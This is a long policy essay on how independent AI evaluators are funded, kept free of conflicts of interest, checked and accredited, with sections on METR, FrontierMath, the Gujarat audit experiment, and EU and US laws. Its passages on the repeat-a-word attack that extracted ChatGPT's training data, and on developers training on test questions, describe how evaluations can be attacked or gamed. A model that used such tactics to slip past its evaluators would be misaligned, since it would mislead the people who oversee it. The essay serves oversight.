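Shared funding does not prove influence. Few donors care about testing AI for catastrophic risks, so the evaluators who do it tend to have the same ones. It is also unclear which way donors would push. A donor with shares in Anthropic may prefer a gentle report, one who fears that AI will destroy humanity may prefer an alarming one, and some donors may have both motives. Shared ties matter most when evaluators appear to confirm each other's findings, because agreement among four organisations with the same funders and former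 colleagues is less reassuring than agreement among four with nothing in common.

Bak-Coleman's argument is mostly about whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators. He anticipates the reply that the donors have moved their shares into charities and the former employees have sold theirs, and answers that his point is about the structure, not individuals' intentions.

### The gaps in AEF-1

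People involved in the Forum responded to that essay by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December 2026, he points out that conflict-of-interest rules are common in medicine, where industry money has a history of biasing studies, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI.

Bak-Coleman invents the case of Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister, Ann, using their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating Ann's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

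The checklist asks only about people who work for both sides at the same time. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Under that rule, Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR in 2025, would have had to disclose his past job when he contributed to the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention that job. Luke Hewitt would probably also have had to disclose that he advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people. OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, and he later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated that model.

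Of these evaluators, the one from METR who was talking to Anthropic about a job had the most direct conflict. Someone negotiating for a job has a clearer reason to please the company than a former employee, who could as easily be a harsh critic as a friendly one. Hewitt's advice concerned persuasion rather than mental health, although he was helping to evaluate a model whose safety report he had worked on.

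AEF-1's general rule is better than its checklist because it covers a pending job offer, which is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator who followed the general rule would disclose the offer, but one who only answered the checklist's questions could truthfully write "No". A fixed period like the one at *PNAS* doesn't leave this to the evaluator's judgement.

AEF-1 bars control by the company whose system is under test. It does not expressly bar control by a rival, although it requires evaluators to disclose a rival's equity stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example shows that AEF-1 would permit such an arrangement, not that anything improper happened.

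The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, have a stricter rule that counts a tie to any company whose drug or device competes with one in the guideline. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The Forum's letter comes closer to this rule by saying that no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but it might still allow a minority investment like Anthropic's.

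Andy's sister owns the shares, so the checklist doesn't cover them. Medical research rules might not cover them either. Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), a veterinary drug company's version of the American federal rules for health research, covers investigators, their spouses and their dependent children. The University of Michigan also includes domestic partners, but neither list includes siblings. Bak-Coleman is right that Andy should disclose the shares, but this gap is not unique to AI.

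Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction, but this rule doesn't cover outside investors. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list, but that doesn't address what a donor owns. Requiring disclosure of large stakes would be reasonable. The rule would need a threshold, because many foundations will own a few shares in an AI company through ordinary funds once it is publicly traded.

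Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't address the influence of future access. I think this is the most serious gap and the hardest to fix with a checklist. If the checklist asked evaluators whether they hoped to return, every evaluator that works inside a company would have to answer "yes."

### The evaluators' side

The organisations he criticises have their own conflict rules, some stricter than AEF-1. METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR tries to remove such conflicts and discloses those that remain. It accepts no payment from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them. Transluce publishes an independence and transparency policy.

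Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks for a fair market price for its evaluations, which must not depend on the result. It accepts no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, limits income from commercial AI developers to 10 percent of its revenue. According to its page *We are committed to transparency*, it has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

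These rules show that the evaluators have thought about the problem, but the rules differ so much that readers have to look up each organisation's policy. A common standard is supposed to make that unnecessary.

METR has also disclosed more than the checklist asks for. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR also announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that Cunningham had come from OpenAI, but a reader of the Frontier Risk Report is unlikely to look for his former job in a progress report from the previous year.

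Another defence is that few people can do this work. Developers employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so evaluators hire from them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. If evaluators had to exclude everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, they would lose some of their best people.

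The scarcity of experts is a good reason not to ban those with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify leaving their ties undisclosed. The *PNAS* rule doesn't stop anyone from publishing, and the cardiologists let conflicted experts contribute what they know. METR could have kept Cunningham on the team and added one line to the checklist. Someone negotiating for a job with the company could help the team understand the data while a colleague writes the conclusions.

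METR can also point to its public conclusion in May that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support a claim in the company's risk report. That is hard to explain if METR simply wanted to please Anthropic. But one critical report doesn't show that different people, working under different pressures, were as frank as they could have been in another.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Forum member that Bak-Coleman exempts from his criticism of the funding, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

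### A test for any report

A reader can check a report's independence by looking for the answers to five questions.

1. Who owns, governs and pays the evaluator, and do any of them have a large stake in the company or a rival?
2. Which of the authors worked for the company or a rival in the past four years, own shares in either, or are discussing a job there?
3. Who chose the questions, the version of the system and the deadline?
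4. Who could change or delay the report, and does it say what they removed?
5. What would the evaluator lose if the company never let it in again?

A report that leaves out an answer about its evaluator's independence deserves less trust than one that admits to a modest conflict of interest. The next step is to imagine the answers printed above the main finding and apply METR's test of whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the finding materially less.

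It also helps to ask which way each tie would bias the evaluator. If the patients' group took money from the chatbot's maker and still reported that 14 percent of the answers were bad, the money would be little reason to doubt the result. If it reported 2 percent, readers should ask to see the questions and the marks.

METR's November assessment is harder to judge. An evaluator who wanted a job at Anthropic might have wanted to please the company, but it isn't obvious which finding would have pleased it. The news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast worried safety researchers, but it may have appealed to investors a few weeks before the company planned to sell shares. Readers can't settle this from the job talks alone, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they would normally turn to.

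## Who should pay for evaluation?

An evaluator can refuse an AI company's shares and job offers, but it still has to pay its staff. The patients' group's test is cheap because volunteers could do the marking. If two nurses each spend five minutes on each of the 200 answers, it takes about 33 hours in total. Testing unreleased models takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and the materials can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder test of hacking skill. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

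The money can come from the company being evaluated, donors, governments, the people who use the results, or a pool that several companies pay into. Each arrangement gives the evaluator a reason to please its funders.

### When the company pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluators it is placing inside the company. This is quick, and the cost falls on the business that profits from the models. But Accenture will presumably want another contract. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic has said that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Apollo Research doesn't let its fee depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but it could still lose future work after a critical report.

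Credit ratings are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own evaluations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that AI companies that choose and pay their evaluators are repeating this mistake. There is some direct evidence that ratings depend on who pays for them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to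 have more business at stake.

### When donors pay

Because METR refuses payment from AI companies, it relies mainly on donations, which have grown quickly. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024.

Those two figures don't measure the same thing, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, more than it received from all its donors that year, so the money presumably came in instalments. Even so, METR clearly has far more money than it did two years ago.

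An evaluator funded by donors can publish bad news about a company without losing income. But donors also decide which subjects get money, and an evaluator can come to depend heavily on a few of them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, lists its larger donations on its page *Support Us*. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 96 percent of the money from donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch would be in serious trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, even if the funder interferes very little in its work.

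A patients' group may also have trouble attracting the donors who pay for tests of catastrophic risk. A local health charity is a more likely source of funding, but it could probably pay to have a few hundred of the chatbot's answers graded and not for a team working inside the company that makes it.

### When governments pay

A government can pay for tests that neither companies nor donors want. METR, for example, has a small contract with the European AI Office. An evaluator that relies on government money has a reason to avoid embarrassing ministers, and a new government may want different tests.

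Governments have also spent too little. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, someone who helped set up the American federal AI safety effort in 2023 recalls that its small evaluation team lacked both the funding and the access to work alongside the leading laboratories. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a similar problem in Europe, where the AI Office is responsible for enforcing safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. Founders Pledge recommends $500,000 for FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, partly to test whether models manipulate people. Private donors are therefore paying for some of the work a public regulator needs.

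### When users pay

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, relies heavily on its members' subscriptions. In 2025 it examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying a person's voice without consent. Subscribers want accurate results, so subscription funding creates the best incentive of any in this list. But once the results are public, people who didn't subscribe benefit just as much, so many will not pay.

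Large customers can afford more but may want to keep the results private. Epoch's clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, and Epoch prefers projects with public results but makes some exceptions. Hospitals could share the cost of testing health chatbots and publish what they find. As buyers, they would be second parties, but they would have no obvious reason to favor the seller.

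### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with around 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to it in January 2025. According to the post, contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay private.

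Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the benchmark, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions except for 50 that Epoch held back. No other AI company had such access. Epoch said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. But a company that can see a test can also gain an advantage by reporting the best of many attempts. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. That doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI's December result came from a different version with more computing power. The 50 hidden questions could expose only a large advantage, because a model that solves a quarter of them has a 95 percent interval of about 15 to 39 percent.

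In *What is Epoch*, Epoch AI calls its late disclosure a mistake and accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. It promises to own its future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access. It still works for OpenAI, the listed client for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, but it now discloses the relationship and says it insists on editorial independence.

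These remedies are sensible because ownership, exclusive access and secrecy caused most of the doubt about o3's score. The score would have been much easier to believe if OpenAI had paid for the same problems openly and Epoch had kept them to itself. The dispute does not show that Epoch wrote easier questions or reported a false score to please OpenAI.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media rates films, games and, since 2023, AI products for parents. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to write guidelines and teaching materials and to choose versions of ChatGPT suitable for families. In 2025 it rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for young people and Google's Gemini a high risk. The ratings may well be right, but parents comparing them should know that Common Sense Media had partnered with OpenAI.

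Common Sense Media and OpenAI grew closer in January 2026, when they agreed to merge their rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI. OpenAI put $10 million behind the campaign. Other child-safety campaigners criticised the compromise as too weak.

Neither announcement described a payment for ratings, and Common Sense Media has been critical of OpenAI. In a November 2025 study with Stanford psychiatrists, it concluded that none of the four chatbots, including ChatGPT, was safe for teenagers seeking mental health support. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but the study came before the joint campaign, and a severe rating of ChatGPT would now embarrass an ally whose money the campaign needs. Common Sense Media should mention the alliance on every rating of a product from OpenAI or its competitors. Changing who pays for the ratings would not remove this tie, because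 OpenAI's money goes to the campaign.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Stories about conflicts of interest can't show how much the payment arrangement matters, because nobody knows what the evaluator would have found under a different one. Duflo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside firm measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, sometimes as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300) per report. This was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

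The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned the auditors at random.
2. They paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
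4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of factories under the old system. In 29 percent of cases there, the auditor had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors.

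Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it threatened closure or cut off power and water in over 70 percent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of its responses to readings just over it.

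The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of the payment method. Auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. A higher fee without re-checks would let auditors keep the extra money and still invent readings. Re-checks would have less effect if factories could keep hiring the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work.

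The experiment is strong evidence for separating auditors' income from the factories' approval. But the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry will pay for its own independent auditors.

AI evaluation also differs from pollution measurement. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from one chimney, but the two nurses in the earlier example disagreed about 30 of 200 answers though both did their best. A bonus for agreement might reward guessing what the other would say. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and 42 audit firms in the first year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and sometimes only one or two evaluators know a subject. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a factory down. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sectors, and suggest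 longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

### Three plans for a common pool

AI companies already have a small research fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes expanding this idea to pay for evaluations. Two more ambitious plans followed in 2026. One is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. The other, by Kalkar and colleagues, would serve independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would approve to check AI systems.

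| | Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025 | Federation of American Scientists, September 2026 | Kalkar and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Leading AI companies, perhaps with donors | Companies that opt in | AI developers, and later companies that use AI |
| Is payment compulsory? | No | No | Yes, by law |
| Who runs the pool | An independent nonprofit | A federal clearinghouse | An administrator that neither companies nor evaluators govern |
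| Who picks the evaluator | The fund | The clearinghouse | An independent committee, from competing bids |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The fees would grow with the industry, though the formula would undercharge a developer that rents its computers instead of buying them. Their plan could start soonest because it needs no new law. But it depends on companies continuing to pay an evaluator they can't choose, perhaps after a report they dislike.

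The Federation of American Scientists would put its clearinghouse under direct government oversight and have it accredit auditors as well as assign them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so they want agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. But a clearinghouse under a federal agency would still be exposed to some of the political pressure on that agency, and an opt-in fee lets the company that most needs an audit stay out.

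Kalkar and colleagues would close that gap with a legal duty to pay. Evaluators would submit their plans, and the committee would reject any that weren't good enough before comparing prices or rotating the work among qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills but could not choose the replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work without seeing the findings. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat design, although it includes no bonus for accuracy.

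Much of this system does not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, which could receive contracts from such a fund. The precedents they cite also support parts of the plan better than the whole. American companies, for example, must pay fees to the board that oversees financial auditors, but they still hire their own auditors. The British system is a closer match because the financial regulator can appoint a reviewer and make the firm pay.

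Some companies favour pooled funding in principle. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic supported it in its June 2026 policy framework, along with safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. No one has yet tested whether Anthropic would pay into a fund that assigned it an evaluator it would not have picked.

A compulsory funding pool would not give evaluators access to models either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the "good side" of companies that give them access voluntarily. If a company gave METR only four days and a slow connection to its model, the pool could pay for better staff but not for more time. The pool therefore needs to come with a duty on companies to open their systems to evaluators.

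The patients' group needs no such access, only a modest sum to pay the nurses, and a fund designed around the largest developers could easily overlook the group. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside some money for open grants to newcomers and for reusable test methods. If a fund spent all its money on teams inside AI companies, groups like this one would have to rely on volunteers.

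## Who holds the evaluators to account?

If nurses grading a health chatbot for a patients' group misread their own marking guide, the group may announce that 14 percent of the chatbot's answers were bad when the true figure is 5 percent. The chatbot's maker would lose customers, and some patients would give up a product that helped them.

Critics, rivals and careful evaluators currently catch most of the mistakes that are discovered. Governments in Europe and the United States are beginning to add formal approval. Companies and governments have also retaliated against evaluators in ways that had little to do with whether their findings were right.

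### Checks that need no law

An evaluator can tell the company about a problem before telling the public. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, including Nicholas Carlini, found that ChatGPT would sometimes print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details, if a user asked it to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, so the company had 90 days to fix the flaw before others could use the same method.

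Notice also lets a company correct the tested answers without improving the rest of the product. If the patients' group sent the maker all 200 questions a month before publishing, engineers could write good answers to those 200 and truthfully report that the chatbot now passed. The group can avoid this by saving dated transcripts before it contacts the maker and sending only the failures that could hurt someone.

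Kalkar and colleagues would give companies a right of reply. A company could respond to a finding by fixing the problem or by explaining why the finding is wrong. The evaluator would then retest, and any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record. The right of reply gives the company no power over the evaluator's text.

Open data also lets outsiders check an evaluator's work. ProPublica published the data behind its 2016 analysis of defendants' risk scores, which found that Black defendants were falsely flagged as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the scoring program, used the data to argue that defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Academics then showed that both sides could be right. If one group reoffends more often than another, an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for high scorers in each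 group and also falsely flag both groups at the same rate.

Three years later the economist Matias Barenstein found an outright mistake in the same files. ProPublica had meant to count who reoffended within two years. It dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. The finding about false flags survived because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added only people who did. Barenstein needed the files, not just the article, to find the error and show how little it changed the main result.

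Outsiders also found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. That July the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research, using its own AI search tool and human experts. It estimated that about 29 percent of the official answers conflicted with the literature. The organisers had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, put the figure at about 18 percent, and promised to keep revising the exam.

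The organisers' method probably made the problem worse, because they kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models get four in five of the sound ones right. The filter removes 760 sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, since a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About 240 questions remain, and about 21 percent of them are faulty, up from 5 percent at the start.

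In the EvalEval Coalition's records, usually only one party has reported a score for a given model on a given test. Peer review does not make up for this, because reviewers read a paper but rarely rerun its tests. Reviewers also often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, each committee rejected around half of the papers that the other accepted.

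Someone with a complaint about an evaluation can usually take it only to the evaluator. A coalition could hear complaints and expel members that ignored them, but a member of the AI Evaluator Forum can disregard the forum's AEF-1 standard and stay. The International Fact-Checking Network, run by the Poynter Institute, goes further. Outside assessors regularly check each member against the network's code on funding, methods, political neutrality and corrections. The public can also complain, and a member that doesn't meet the code can lose its certificate.

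The certificate mattered because Meta paid only certified groups to check posts on Facebook. In August 2023 Meta suspended RMIT FactLab, an Australian group whose certificate had lapsed. The network lost some of its power over these groups in January 2025, when Meta announced it would end the programme in the United States. An AI coalition would need a similar customer, such as hospitals that accept reports only from members in good standing.

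### What evaluators should keep secret

Other people can catch mistakes only in material they can see, but some material is dangerous to publish or loses its value once public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a note from the Canadian member of the international network of AI institutes, first recommends that evaluators publish much the same record that the network's guide calls for, and disclose any conflicts of interest. It then lists three things to consider withholding.

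| What to withhold | Why | What to publish instead | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with dangerous content, such as weapon-making | The answers could help an attacker | How the evaluator built and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples | Vetted people with a legitimate need |
| Methods for getting past safeguards | They amount to instructions for misuse | A general description of the test | The developer and government institutes |
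| Ordinary test questions | Developers may train on them, which makes later scores useless | Part of the set | An impartial third party |

Held-back questions also help catch contamination. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators need to hold back a large share, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones.

The evaluator decides what to withhold, so it could hide a badly designed test by claiming to protect the public. A second evaluator could check the withheld material in confidence. For instance, the patients' group could give its unpublished questions to a nursing school outside the coalition, which would compare them with the published ones and mark a sample of the answers again. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the government institutes agree evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. Confidential checking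 is one way to meet that aim when full publication isn't safe.

Developers need the details of a flaw to fix it, so the Canadian institute would share those with them. The dispute over FrontierMath showed that this isn't a reason to give them the whole test.

### What accreditation checks

More basically, buyers of evaluations can't tell which evaluators are competent. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, points out that clients can look up an auditor's impressive career online but can't learn whether the auditor has ever done this kind of work. He would build accreditation before anything else. Fathom has a stake in the subject, since it campaigns for laws that would create approved evaluators.

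Other industries base accreditation on two international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, that it has checked its methods, and that it knows how uncertain its measurements are. It must look for threats to its impartiality and, where it can, compare its results with those of other laboratories. It must mark any change it makes to a report after issuing it. Someone who did not do the original work must decide or review the outcome of a complaint.

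The patients' group could adopt much of this without being certified. It could have a doctor who marked none of the answers hear the maker's complaint, and it could post a dated list of corrections beside the 14 percent figure.

The inspection standard classifies inspection bodies by their independence. Its strictest category, type A, excludes anyone who designs, makes, sells, buys or uses the things they inspect. The laboratory standard has no such ban, so a chatbot maker's own test team could in principle qualify. A reader who sees "accredited" on a report therefore needs to know which standard the evaluator met, and for what work.

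Accreditation also can't supply a good test where none exists. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator may apply a method perfectly even though the method doesn't support the conclusion. Two accredited laboratories could run BBQ correctly and both mistake poor reasoning for prejudice. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hidden tests of the evaluators, as in some forensic laboratories. An organiser might add 20 answers with known errors to those the nurses review, without telling them, and count how many they caught. But nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions to accredit AI evaluators in this way.

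### Europe's plan to score evaluators

The European Union has started to design a system for grading evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer that signs must have independent evaluators test its most capable general-purpose models, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

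Under the Code, a qualified evaluator must know the subject, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code calls the evaluators "independent", but its list of qualifications includes nothing about shares, fees or job offers.

The European Commission's AI Office is trying to fill that gap. On 15 July 2026 it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the report the office published in October. The office would score evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly welcomed the idea but wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The office says the report reflects its current view,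 which may change.

The developer still chooses its evaluator, but it must explain the choice to the AI Office and pass on the evaluator's report as far as confidentiality allows. The office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, including some about outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). A company that sends misleading information can face a fine. These duties fall on developers, so the office's main sanction against a careless evaluator would probably be a low score.

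Even the basic questions about embedded evaluators are still open. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks who should grade them, when a company may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies or wait before joining one.

### Who would approve American evaluators

American lawmakers mostly want private evaluators that a government approves, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey of bills, executive actions and industry plans, warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. Officials who approve an evaluator will have to judge its methods before the field has agreed which methods are good.

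Kalkar and colleagues compare the main laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Must companies use them? | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | Government Operations Agency | No | Evaluators must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted | Department of Consumer Protection | No | A trial with up to five evaluators |
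| Illinois SB 315, enacted | No authority named | Yes, the largest developers, yearly from 2028 | Auditors must be financially independent of the developers |
| Ohio HB 628, proposed | Attorney general | No | The state can revoke a licence if the evaluator's methods become obsolete |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year | Evaluators get broad immunity from lawsuits |
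| FRONTIER Act, federal bill | Department of Commerce | Yes, the very largest developers, twice a year | Certain failures require revocation |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an applicant for an evaluator's licence to write its own plan for testing developers, and a Commerce Department official would have to find every element adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, the evaluator departed from it in a way that mattered, or a change compromised the evaluator's independence from the AI industry.

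An evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives evaluators a strong reason to record the problems they find. But the bill defines an acceptably safe model as one whose benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and people will disagree about that in almost any case short of a disaster.

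Revocation is also hard to use when few evaluators exist. After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms were left to audit most big American companies, so the government has had reason to avoid destroying another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a supervisor review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. Before considering revocation, the supervisor could order corrections, make the evaluator repeat the work at its own expense, or pause new assignments.

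A bill in the New York State Legislature addresses the problem of evaluators who hope for a job at the company they evaluate. It would let the state office that accredits evaluation organizations bar their staff from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave.

### Who is liable for a bad certificate?

If an approved evaluator passes the health chatbot and a patient then takes a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice, the patient might sue the maker, the evaluator or both. Fathom says liability questions are almost entirely unresolved, and argues that this discourages people from becoming evaluators and leaves insurers unable to price the risk.

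Some proposals give legal protection to the company being evaluated. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of California's law would have presumed that a developer with a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described this kind of protection as the incentive for companies to join a voluntary scheme. The presumption does not appear in the digest of the final law. Connecticut has kept a weaker benefit that lets a verified company use its verification as supporting evidence in a civil case.

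The Great American AI Act would instead protect the evaluator from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. It would cover an evaluator that carelessly forgot to test the chatbot's answers about painkillers, but not one that hid the results.

There is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators some protection from liability. The NTIA quotes a view that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as in finance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An evaluator that feared a ruinous lawsuit might check only that a chatbot displays a warning and avoid the harder question of whether its advice is safe. But nearly complete immunity would leave revocation as the main penalty for careless work, and officials may hesitate to use it. Compulsory insurance and a cap on damages would preserve some incentive to be careful without bankrupting a small evaluator over one mistake.

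### Whom approval could shut out

Official approval can protect weak evaluators from competition. In 1975 American financial regulators began to recognise certain credit rating agencies. Many rules came to depend on those agencies' ratings, which guaranteed the agencies customers whether or not the ratings were good. The regulators had no formal criteria for newcomers, and by 2000 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. Those three gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis.

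Established AI evaluators already have some influence over who will join them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop chose experts by their track record, and members of the AI Office's existing network of evaluators mostly only had to mention their membership. This is a sensible way to get good advice, but it means experienced organisations helped shape the criteria for scoring new ones.

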